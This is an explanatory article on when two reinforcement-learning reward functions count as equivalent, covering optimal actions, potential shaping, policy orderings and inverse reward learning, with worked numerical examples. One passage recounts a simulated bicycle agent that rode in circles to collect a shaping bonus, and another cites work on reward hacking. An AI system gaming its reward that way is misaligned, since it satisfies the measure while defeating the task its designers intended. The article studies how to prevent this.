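# When Two Reward Functions Count as Equivalent: Optimal Policies, Policy Rankings, Entropy-Regularised Policies and Trajectory Rankings

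## Rewards, policies and what it means for two rewards to agree

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from a numerical reward. A reward function assigns a number to everything that can happen in a single step, and the agent looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. A designer can write the reward function by hand, or an algorithm can infer it from data, such as an expert's demonstrations or a person's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Researchers call the second approach reward learning.

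Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward, for instance, does not change which behaviour is best. Anyone who alters a reward function, or recovers one from data, therefore needs to know whether the new function is equivalent to the original, and the answer depends on what "equivalent" means. Two reward functions may have the same best behaviour but rank the others differently. They may give the same ranking of all behaviours. They may produce the same slightly random behaviour in an agent that usually, but not always, picks the better action, or they may put individual histories in the same order. Some of these conditions do not imply others.

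### The formal setting

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, A, \tau, \mu_0, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is a set of states and $A$ is a set of actions. The transition function $\tau(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\mu_0$ is the probability distribution of the first state. The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to each transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. The discount $\gamma$, strictly between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

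A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It may randomise, and it is stationary, meaning that the probabilities depend on the state and not on the time. One run through the environment is a trajectory $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$G(\xi) = R(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \gamma\, R(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2, s_3) + \cdots$$

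With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives after two steps adds 8.1 to the return. The policy value is the average return over the trajectories that a policy generates, starting from $\mu_0$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}[G(\xi)].$$

It is often useful to ask the same question from one particular state. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return of $\pi$ from state $s$. The Q-function then gives the expected return of taking action $a$ in $s$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards, and the advantage measures how much better that first action is than what $\pi$ does on average:

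$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big), \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

For an agent that acts as well as possible, we write these functions as $Q^\star$, $V^\star$ and $A^\star$. An action is optimal in a state if it maximises $Q^\star$ there. Since $V^\star(s) = \max_a Q^\star(s,a)$, the advantage $A^\star$ is zero for optimal actions and negative for the rest.

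A policy can reach the highest possible $J$ and still take suboptimal actions in states it never visits. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call a policy optimal only if it takes only optimal actions in every state. Under this convention, two rewards have the same optimal policies exactly when they have the same optimal actions in every state.

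Unless stated otherwise, we assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable from some starting state, and that the environment ($\tau$ and $\mu_0$) and the discount are fixed. Reachability is a weak assumption, because we can delete the states that no trajectory reaches. Fixing the environment is a much stronger assumption, and several kinds of agreement fail without it.

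Trajectories in this model are infinite, so the standard way to represent a task that ends is to add a terminal state, where every action leads back to that state with reward zero.

In a fixed environment, the reward need not depend on the successor $s'$. Skalse and Abate point out that averaging $R(s,a,S')$ over the possible successors gives a simpler reward on state-action pairs with the same $J$ and the same $Q^\star$. But the averaged reward can replace the original only under that transition function. Keeping $s'$ makes it possible to see which agreements between rewards persist when the environment changes and which hold only in the current one.

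### Sorting rewards into classes

Several objects can be computed from a reward function, such as the optimal policies, the ranking of all policies by $J$, or a softmax policy, in which better actions get exponentially higher probabilities. Any such computation $f$ sorts reward functions into classes, with $R_1$ and $R_2$ in the same class when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this sorting the invariance partition of $f$. Each sense in which two rewards can agree corresponds to one of these partitions.

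Partitions can then be compared. One sorting $f$ is at least as fine as another sorting $g$ if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

If rewards that agree under $f$ always agree under $g$, then every class of $g$ is a union of classes of $f$. If some rewards also agree under $g$ but not under $f$, then $f$ is strictly finer than $g$, and agreement under $f$ is the stronger condition.

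If $f(R)$ determines $g(R)$, then $f$ is at least as fine as $g$, because any two rewards that agree under $f$ also agree under $g$. Since $V^\star$ is the maximum of $Q^\star$ over actions, two rewards with the same $Q^\star$ must have the same $V^\star$. But two rewards with the same $V^\star$ can have different $Q^\star$. For example, if an agent makes one choice between two actions and then stops, the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give $V^\star = 1$, but their Q-functions differ.

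Some pairs of sortings are not comparable, as the same small problem shows. The rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same $V^\star$ but different optimal actions, while (1, 0) and (2, 0) have the same set of optimal actions but different $V^\star$. Neither sorting is finer than the other, so the relation is only a partial order. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources of information always gives something strictly finer than either one, as it does here.

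Let $f$ be a source of data about an unknown true reward $R^\star$, and $g$ what someone wants to compute with the learned reward. Even with unlimited data, a learning algorithm may settle on any reward in the same $f$-class as $R^\star$. This ambiguity is harmless for computing $g$ exactly when $f$ is at least as fine as $g$. If $f$ is too coarse, nothing computed from $f$ can recover the missing information. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is idealised, since real data sets are finite and people seldom generate data in quite the way the algorithm assumes.

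A convenient way to describe a class is to list the changes that turn one reward in it into another. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$ holds exactly when some change from a set $T$ turns $R_1$ into $R_2$, then $f$ determines the reward "up to" $T$. A larger $T$ means a coarser sorting of rewards. Most of the theory uses a few basic changes, alone or in combination.

### Scaling, redistribution and masks

Positive scaling multiplies the reward by a constant $c > 0$, so $R' = cR$. This also multiplies every return and policy value by $c$. The constant must be positive because a negative one would make the best policy the worst.

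Successor redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues call S'-redistribution, moves reward between the possible successors of an action while keeping the expected value for each state and action:

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(R'(s,a,s') - R(s,a,s')\big) = 0 \quad \text{for all } s, a.$$

Suppose an action leads to state $x$ with probability ¼ and to state $y$ with probability ¾. A reward of 4 at $x$ and 0 at $y$ has an expected value of 1, and so does a reward of 1 at both states. Replacing one with the other changes no policy's value, although it can change an individual trajectory's return. The equality depends on the transition probabilities, because if each state had probability ½ instead, the first reward would average 2 and the second would still average 1.

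A mask allows any change to the reward on a stated set of transitions and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. The masked transitions are usually ones that never happen. Skalse and colleagues distinguish impossible transitions, which have probability zero under $\tau$, from unreachable ones, which lie on no possible trajectory from a starting state. When every state is reachable, the two sets are the same. Masking them is then a special case of successor redistribution, because changing the reward on a transition with probability zero doesn't change the expected reward.

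### Potential shaping

The remaining basic change came out of a practical problem. Rewards are often sparse, so designers add hints to speed up learning, and a badly chosen hint can change the task. In the standard cautionary example, from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their account, in which the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

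Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that cannot do this. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, with $\Phi = 0$ at terminal states. Potential shaping adds the discounted change in potential to every transition:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

To see the effect, add up the shaping terms along the first $n$ steps of a trajectory:

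$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes. Arriving at $s_1$ contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and leaving $s_1$ one step later contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the two cancel, and the same happens at every intermediate state. Only the ends survive. As $n$ grows, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ goes to zero, because $\gamma < 1$ and a function on finitely many states is bounded. What remains is

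$$G'(\xi) = G(\xi) - \Phi(s_0), \qquad J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{S_0 \sim \mu_0}[\Phi(S_0)].$$

The policy does not affect where the trajectory begins, so every policy's value shifts by the same constant and the differences between policies stay the same. At a given state $s$, both $V^\pi(s)$ and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ fall by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantage does not change.

To see the cancellation in numbers, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let $\Phi$ equal 5 on one middle state and 0 everywhere else, including the start. Entering the middle state adds $0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$. Leaving it adds $0.9 \times 0 - 5 = -5$ one step later, which is discounted to $-4.5$, so the total is zero. If the agent stays in the middle state for one extra step, it collects $4.5$ for entering, $0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.45$ for staying and $0.81 \times (-5) = -4.05$ for leaving, and the total is again zero.

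Riding the bicycle in circles fails for the same reason. Klassen illustrates this with an undiscounted toy problem in which each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If every step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, one step forward and one step back give a net reward of +1, and the agent can repeat the loop forever. If the bonus is replaced by a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, stepping back loses those 3 points and the loop again totals −2. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects the popular version of this argument by pointing out that single steps around a loop may have positive shaping reward. The guarantee applies to the discounted total, which no policy can improve by looping.

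Potential shaping can shift the returns of trajectories from different initial states by different amounts, even though it shifts the values of all policies equally. If two initial states are equally likely and have potentials 0 and 10, trajectories from the first keep their returns, trajectories from the second lose 10, and every policy's value falls by 5. The returns of all possible trajectories shift equally only when the potential equals a constant $k$ on all initial states. Skalse and colleagues call such a potential $k$-initial.

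The potential must be zero on terminal states. If a terminal state had potential 5 in the example above, shaping would add 4.5 to the reward for entering it. Penalties of 0.5 per step would offset this if the episode continued, but it ends before they apply, so the agent has a reason to prefer that ending. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that violating this condition changes the solution a learner reaches.

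When the task never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case of shaping, with $\Phi(s) = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. In tasks that end, the agent collects the constant only while the episode lasts, so a positive constant can make it prefer longer episodes.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any reward change other than shaping and positive scaling may produce suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the MDP. This result concerns changes that must be safe whatever the transition probabilities are. In one known environment, successor redistribution is safe too, and so is the still wider family of optimality-preserving transformations, which leave the optimal actions in every state unchanged.

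Adding two shaping terms gives another shaping term, so rewards that differ only by shaping form equivalence classes. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) searches within a class for a reward that is easier to understand, using a neural network as the potential. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups all rewards into these classes and treats each class as one objective when an agent prepares for the worst of several possible rewards. Shaping preserves comparisons between policies under one reward, but it can change which of two rewards gives the lower value, and therefore which is the worst case, unless the average potential at the start is zero.

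All of these senses of equivalence concern objectives, so equivalent rewards can still produce different results in learning. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko improved the results of shaping in deep reinforcement learning by adding a constant to the potential, which should make no difference in the idealised theory.

### A running example

A small example is enough to show how the notions of equivalence differ. An agent starts in a single state and chooses one of three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Each action leads with certainty to the same terminal state, where the episode ends. Here are five reward functions for the task.

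| Reward | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| $R_2$ | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| $R_3$ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| $R_4$ | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| $R_5$ | 8 | 7 | 5 |

There are three possible trajectories, one for each action, and the return of each is the number in the table. A policy is a triple of probabilities $(p_a, p_b, p_c)$, and its value is the weighted average $J = p_a R(a) + p_b R(b) + p_c R(c)$. For example, a policy that chooses $a$ and $c$ with probability 1/2 each has value 1.5 under $R_1$.

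Here, scaling multiplies every entry in a row by the same positive number. Shaping adds the same number to every entry, because the terminal potential is zero and the shaping term is therefore $-\Phi(\text{start})$ whichever action the agent picks. Successor redistribution can change only the rewards for transitions that never occur, because each action has a single possible successor.

Which of $R_2$, $R_3$, $R_4$ and $R_5$ is "the same" reward as $R_1$?

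## Having the same optimal policies

All five rewards are equivalent if we only compare their optimal policies. Action $a$ has the highest reward in every row of the table, so an agent that plans perfectly will choose $a$ under any of them. The order of the other actions doesn't matter, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent even though $b$ has a higher reward than $c$ under $R_1$ and the reverse is true under $R_2$.

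### Ties and shared optima

Let $O_R(s)$ be the set of optimal actions in state $s$ under reward $R$, so that an optimal policy is one that always chooses from these sets. Without ties, each of these sets has a single member, and two rewards either agree on it or don't. With ties, agreement about what is optimal could mean any of three things:

- Overlap: $O_R(s)$ and $O_{R'}(s)$ have an action in common in every state, so at least one policy is optimal under both rewards.
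- Containment: $O_R(s) \subseteq O_{R'}(s)$ in every state, so every policy that is optimal under $R$ is also optimal under $R'$.
- Equality: $O_R(s) = O_{R'}(s)$ in every state, so the two rewards have exactly the same optimal policies.

Overlap is not an equivalence relation, because it is not transitive. In the three-action task, the rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, 3, 0) share the optimal policy that always picks $a$, and (3, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 0) share the optimal policy that always picks $b$. But (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0) have no optimal policy in common. Every policy earns 0 under the zero reward, so every policy is optimal and the zero reward overlaps with every other reward. For example, it overlaps with both $R_1$ and $-R_1$, even though $-R_1$ makes $c$ the best action and $a$ the worst.

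Containment is transitive but not symmetric, and its direction matters when planning with a learned reward. If the optimal sets of the learned reward lie inside those of the true reward, any policy the planner returns is optimal under the true reward, however it breaks ties. The learned reward may exclude some equally good actions without lowering the return achieved. If the containment runs the other way, the planner can return a policy that does badly under the true reward. For example, the optimal sets of the zero reward contain those of every other reward, so a planner that uses it may return $c$.

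Rewards fall into classes only if we require their sets of optimal actions to be equal. Someone observing an optimal agent can identify its class only if the agent's behaviour reveals all of $O_R(s)$, the set of optimal actions in each state $s$. Skalse and colleagues therefore state their theorem for a maximally supportive policy, one that takes every optimal action with positive probability. An agent that always picks $a$ might have the reward (3, 2, 0) or (3, 3, 0), but if we know that it plays every optimal action, we can rule out the second. Skalse and colleagues also assume that the policy depends on the reward only through the sets of optimal actions. Otherwise an agent could, in principle, encode its entire reward function in the decimal digits of the probability with which it picks one tied action over another.

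*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) considers every rule that maps a reward to a non-empty set of optimal actions in each state, and proves that only the rule that returns all the optimal actions identifies the class of rewards with the same optimal policies. Suppose a rule returns just $\{a\}$ when $a$ and $b$ tie. It must also return $\{a\}$ for a reward under which only $a$ is optimal, so an observer can't tell the two rewards apart even though their optimal policies differ.

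The general proof repeats this step. If a rule leaves out some optimal actions for one reward, take a second reward whose optimal actions are exactly those the rule returned. Either the rule returns the same set for this second reward, and so fails to distinguish two inequivalent rewards, or it returns a smaller set and the step is repeated with that set. Because the sets are finite and never empty, the first case must eventually occur.

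### The condition on the reward

Which changes to a reward leave every $O_R(s)$ as it was? Skalse and colleagues give an exact answer. They call $R'$ an optimality-preserving transformation of $R$ if there is some function $\Psi$ from states to numbers such that, for all $s$ and $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big) \le \Psi(s), \quad \text{with equality if and only if } a \in O_R(s).$$

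$\Psi(s)$ can be read as a proposed value for state $s$. The left-hand side is then the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ once and then receives the proposed value of the next state. The condition requires that this return never exceeds $\Psi(s)$, and that it equals $\Psi(s)$ exactly when $a$ is optimal under the original reward.

$R$ and $R'$ have the same optimal actions in every state if and only if such a $\Psi$ exists. The proof is short because $\Psi$ is the optimal value function of the new reward.

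Suppose first that the condition holds. Every state has at least one optimal action under $R$, so some action always attains equality, and therefore

$$\Psi(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big).$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation for $R'$, in which the value of a state equals the value of its best action. It has only one solution. If $D$ is the largest difference between two solutions at any state, the right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma D$, so $D \le \gamma D$, which means $D = 0$ because $\gamma < 1$. The optimal value function of $R'$ satisfies the equation, so $\Psi$ is that function. The left-hand side of the condition is then the optimal Q-function of $R'$, and the condition means that an action is optimal under $R'$ exactly when it is optimal under $R$.

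For the other direction, suppose that $R$ and $R'$ have the same optimal actions, and let $\Psi$ be the optimal value function of $R'$. No action is worth more than the best one, so the inequality holds. Equality holds exactly for the actions optimal under $R'$, which by assumption are the actions optimal under $R$.

The condition can also serve as a recipe for building every reward in the class. Choose any $\Psi$, with $\Psi = 0$ at terminal states. Then choose a shortfall $\delta(s,a)$ for each action, equal to zero for the optimal actions and to any positive number for the others (at a terminal state every action is optimal, so the shortfall is zero). Finally, set the expected reward to

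$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}[R'(s,a,S')] = \Psi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}[\Psi(S')] - \delta(s,a).$$

The original reward corresponds to $\Psi = V^\star$ and $\delta = -A^\star$. Potential shaping replaces $\Psi$ with $\Psi - \Phi$ and leaves the shortfalls $\delta$ unchanged. Positive scaling multiplies both by the same constant, and successor redistribution changes neither. The general transformation also allows any new shortfall for each suboptimal action, as long as it stays above zero, so an action that is far worse than optimal under one reward can be only slightly worse under the other.

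The condition can permit more than shaping and scaling because it depends on both $\tau$ and the actions that are optimal under $R$. Bahrpeyma stresses that the theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes nothing about either.

In the running example, $R_2$ is an optimality-preserving transformation of $R_1$, with $\Psi = 3$ at the start and $\Psi = 0$ at the terminal state. Under $R_2$, action $a$ gives $3 + \gamma \cdot 0 = 3$, which equals $\Psi(\text{start})$, while $b$ gives 0 and $c$ gives 2, both strictly less. At the terminal state, every action gives 0 and is optimal. The shortfalls of $(a, b, c)$ from the optimal value are $(0, 1, 3)$ under $R_1$ and $(0, 3, 1)$ under $R_2$. No combination of shaping and scaling turns $R_1$ into $R_2$, because those changes can only multiply all the shortfalls by a common factor.

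### How coarse the notion is

In each state, the set of optimal actions can be any non-empty subset of $A$, and there are $2^{|A|} - 1$ of those. The number of classes is therefore

$$(2^{|A|} - 1)^{|S|}.$$

Every combination occurs, because we can set $\Psi = 0$ everywhere and give a reward of 0 to the actions that are to be optimal and −1 to the rest. With 10 states and 4 actions there are $15^{10}$ classes, or about $5.8 \times 10^{11}$. All actions in a terminal state tie by definition, so terminal states don't add to the count, and the running example has only seven classes. All five rewards in the table belong to the class in which only $a$ is optimal.

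This number is finite, while there are uncountably many ways to order policies. In the three-action task, the rewards $(1, x, 0)$ with $x$ strictly between 0 and 1 all belong to the same class as $R_1$. The policy that always picks $b$ has value $x$, and a policy that picks $a$ with probability $p$ and $c$ otherwise has value $p$, so the first policy is better exactly when $x > p$. For two different values of $x$, the order of these two policies is reversed whenever $p$ lies strictly between those values, so each $x$ gives a different ordering.

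Data from an optimal policy can therefore never reveal the policy ordering. Skalse and Abate prove this by the same counting argument. The set of optimal actions for each state can take only finitely many values, which cannot distinguish uncountably many orderings. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because its behaviour doesn't contain the missing information. An agent that makes large mistakes less often than small ones reveals more about the reward, which is why softmax demonstrators are so useful in theory. An optimal agent makes no mistakes, so an observer learns that $b$ and $c$ are worse than $a$ but not how much worse.

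Skalse and Abate also find that the assumption of optimality is not robust to any misspecification. A learner that assumes a maximally supportive demonstrator treats the actions observed in each state as all the optimal ones. If the demonstrator follows any other rule, then for some reward the observed actions differ from the optimal ones, and the learner infers a reward in the wrong equivalence class. Even one suboptimal action can cause this error, because the learner treats it as optimal.

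But being in the wrong class isn't always harmful. If the demonstrator leaves out some tied optimal actions, the learner will wrongly conclude that they are suboptimal. Skalse and colleagues point out that this has mild consequences for planning, since no suboptimal action becomes optimal. The learned optimal sets lie inside the true ones, which is the harmless direction described earlier. If the demonstrator instead takes a suboptimal action by mistake, the learner will treat it as optimal, and a planner may choose it.

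### Where the right optimal actions are enough

For a planner that finds an exact optimum in the same environment and with the same discount, only the optimal actions matter, so using $R_2$ in place of $R_1$ loses no value. This holds even if the distribution of starting states changes, because $O_R(s)$ does not depend on where the agent began.

Designers who add bonuses to speed up learning often aim for this standard. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes several methods intended to preserve the original task's optimal policies. It also gives an example of a guarantee that failed. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues found a way to convert any bonus into a potential-based form, but in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can alter the optimal policy. Their replacement, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, gradually reduces the bonus so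 that the guarantee holds by the end of training.

$R_1$ and $R_2$ have the same optimal policies when action $a$ is available, but not when it is unavailable. Without $a$, a planner that uses $R_2$ picks $c$, worth 0 under $R_1$, instead of $b$, worth 2. Limiting the use of $a$ causes a smaller loss. If the agent may choose $a$ at most half the time, the best policy under $R_1$ uses $b$ for the other half and has a value of 2.5. The best policy under $R_2$ uses $c$ instead, and its value under $R_1$ is only 1.5.

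Even without a new constraint, an imperfect planner can choose the wrong policy. Practical reinforcement learning algorithms don't always find a global optimum, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole policy ordering. Suppose an algorithm has narrowed its choice to the policies (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2). Under $R_1$ the first is better, with a value of 2.8 against 2.4. Under $R_2$ these values are reversed, so an algorithm using $R_2$ picks the policy that is worse under $R_1$.

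Changes to the environment can do still more damage, because the class allows successor redistribution, which depends on the transition probabilities, and the resulting error has no upper limit. Rewards of −197 and 199 at two equally likely successors average 1, but if the probabilities become ¼ and ¾, the average rises to 100. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if two environments have different transition probabilities for a state-action pair, redistribution in the first can give that pair any expected reward in the second. They note that the result relies on rewards that may depend on the successor state. Restricting rewards to state-action pairs removes this problem, but it doesn't help with $R_1$ and $R_2$, which need no dependence on the successor.

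A different discount also breaks the guarantee. Suppose someone shapes a reward with $\gamma = 0.9$, using a potential of 100 on one state and 0 elsewhere, and a planner then uses $\gamma = 0.8$. Entering the state adds 90. Leaving it one step later subtracts 100, which the planner discounts to 80, so each visit adds a spurious 10, and a larger potential would add more. Skalse and Abate use this construction to show that, unless actions have no effect on the transitions, some shaping with the wrong discount always changes which policies are optimal. They find this surprising, because researchers tend to choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely work out which one a demonstrator used.

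### When the agent visits only some of the states

So far the observer has seen the optimal actions in every state. Trajectories show these actions only in the states the agent visits, and an optimal agent may avoid much of its environment.

Suppose an agent can either finish at the start for a reward of 3 or take a detour that gives no reward and leads to a state $d$, where it chooses between two final actions with rewards of 2 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the detour is worth at most $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, so an optimal agent finishes at the start and never reaches $d$. Swapping the two rewards in $d$ would not change its trajectories, so they contain no evidence about which action is better there.

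The rewards in $d$ are still partly constrained, however. If one of them rose to 10, the detour would be worth 9 and the agent would take it. The observer can therefore rule out a reward of 10, unless entering $d$ is also penalised. With a reward of −7 for entering $d$, the detour is worth only 2 and the agent again finishes at once.

Skalse and colleagues generalise the condition on $\Psi$ to capture this. The set of actions that attain equality must match $O_R(s)$ in the visited states, but it can be any non-empty set in the others. The inequality must still hold everywhere, so the reward for leaving the visited region has to compensate for a high value outside it.

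The resulting guarantee covers an agent that starts where the demonstrator started and makes no errors. If the agent starts in $d$ or something pushes it there, a planner using the learned reward may choose either action.

### The set of rewards that fit the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of reward learning that infers a reward from observed behaviour. Much recent work in it studies the feasible set, which contains every reward under which the demonstrated policy is optimal. Membership in this set is a weaker requirement than equality of optimal sets. A reward $r(s,a)$ belongs to it if there is a function $v$ such that

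$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}[v(S')] \le v(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

with equality for every state-action pair that the demonstrator visits. The function $v$ plays the role of $\Psi$, but "if and only if" has become "if". Other actions may attain equality too.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) expresses the equality part as a single equation, in which the demonstrator's value equals the average of $v$ over the starting states. The gap between the two is the sum of the shortfalls at each state-action pair, weighted by how often the demonstrator visits it. No term can be negative, so the gap is zero only if every visited pair has zero shortfall. All the constraints are linear, so the set is a polytope (a many-sided solid with flat faces) once the scale of the rewards is fixed.

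Because the inequalities are not strict, the zero reward satisfies them whatever the demonstrator does. Kim and colleagues exclude it by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, but a constant reward still meets these conditions and is just as useless. They propose two remedies. The first is to require a positive shortfall for state-action pairs that no demonstrator visits, which in effect assumes that the demonstrators took every optimal action. The second is to choose the reward in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy.

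Their main contribution is a way to learn from demonstrators who are not optimal. If a bound on how far each demonstrator is from optimal is known, it adds one linear constraint, and a learner can intersect the resulting sets of reward functions. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy when both were scored by the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while for a standard maximum-entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

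The measure tests only for overlap. It is zero whenever the truly optimal policy is among the optima of the learned reward, so a constant reward would get a perfect score. In a second, more demanding experiment, a small language model learned from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The experiment measured how often the learned model preferred an optimal answer to a nearly optimal one. A constant reward scores 0.5, while the new method averaged 0.702 and the maximum-entropy method 0.323. Both experiments depend on bounds for the demonstrators' errors, and such bounds may not be available in practice.

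Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, accept that the feasible set will stay large and ask which reward to use when the environment changes. Different rewards in the set can lead to different policies in the new environment, so picking one arbitrarily is risky. They propose using the average over a bounded part of the set, chosen so that no deterministic policy gets more weight than another. For an optimal deterministic expert, this average, after rescaling, is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for all other actions in every state the expert visits.

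At the start of the running example, the average reward is therefore (1, 0, 0). It treats $b$ and $c$ as equal, which is reasonable because seeing the expert choose only $a$ gives no grounds for preferring $R_1$ to $R_2$. If $a$ becomes unavailable, a planner that breaks the tie with a coin flip gets an expected value of 1 under either reward. This avoids the risk of confidently choosing the worse action, but it also prevents the planner from reliably choosing the better one.

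In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction of every movement action and found that a planner with the average reward tended to replay the expert's actions. This would be right if the expert valued the actions themselves but a mistake if the expert cared about the destination, and we cannot tell from the demonstrations which was the case.

Observing the same agent in several environments can supply the missing information about its reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in a single environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward, and that environments with different transitions can reduce it. The type of feedback also matters. With only five queries, demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than comparisons between trajectories did, because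 one demonstration implies that many alternatives are no better. With unlimited queries, comparisons narrowed it down more.

Requiring two rewards to have the same optimal policies in every environment leaves few ways for them to differ. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines rewards that depend only on the state as equivalent when they meet this requirement, and observes that positive scaling and adding a constant both preserve equivalence. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds the unknown reward to a known task reward that can vary. Scaling the unknown reward can then change the optimal policies, because it changes that reward's weight against the task reward. Two unknown rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every such task if and only if they differ by a constant.

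## Ranking all policies the same way

A planner that may stop short of the optimum needs a reward that also ranks the suboptimal policies correctly. Two rewards $R$ and $R'$ have the same policy ordering if, for every pair of stationary policies, including randomised ones,

$$J(\pi_1) > J(\pi_2) \iff J'(\pi_1) > J'(\pi_2).$$

Ties carry over as well, because two policies tie exactly when neither is strictly better.

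Skalse and colleagues left this notion to future work in their catalogue of invariances. Skalse and Abate then settled it in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two rewards have the same policy ordering if and only if positive scaling, potential shaping and successor redistribution, in some combination, turn one into the other. In terms of expected rewards, there must be a constant $c > 0$ and a potential $\Phi$ such that, for all $s$ and $a$,

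$$\mathbb{E}[R'(s,a,S')] = c\,\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,S')] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')] - \Phi(s).$$

We already know that none of the three changes can reorder policies, which proves half of the theorem. The harder half is to show that two rewards that rank all policies the same way can differ only by these changes. An optimality-preserving transformation can give each suboptimal action a new shortfall of any positive size. To preserve the whole ordering, a transformation must multiply all the shortfalls by the same factor.

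### Policy value as a dot product

The proof starts from the occupancy measure of a policy, which records the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take each action in each state:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{P}_\pi(S_t = s, A_t = a).$$

Write $r(s,a)$ for the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,S')]$. Each visit to the pair $(s,a)$ earns $r(s,a)$ on average, so

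$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a) = d_\pi \cdot r.$$

This separates the policy from the reward. Two rewards have the same vector $r$ exactly when they differ by successor redistribution, which is one of the three changes.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use an environment small enough to write out in full. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, "go to 0" and "go to 1", which always succeed. The agent starts in either state with probability ½, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The four deterministic policies have these occupancy measures:

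| Policy | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always go to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always go to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The average of the last two rows equals three quarters of the first row plus one quarter of the second, since both are (0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75). Policy value is linear in the occupancy measure, so the four policies' values satisfy the same relation under every reward. No reward can therefore rank both "go" policies above the other two. Only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of these four policies come from any reward.

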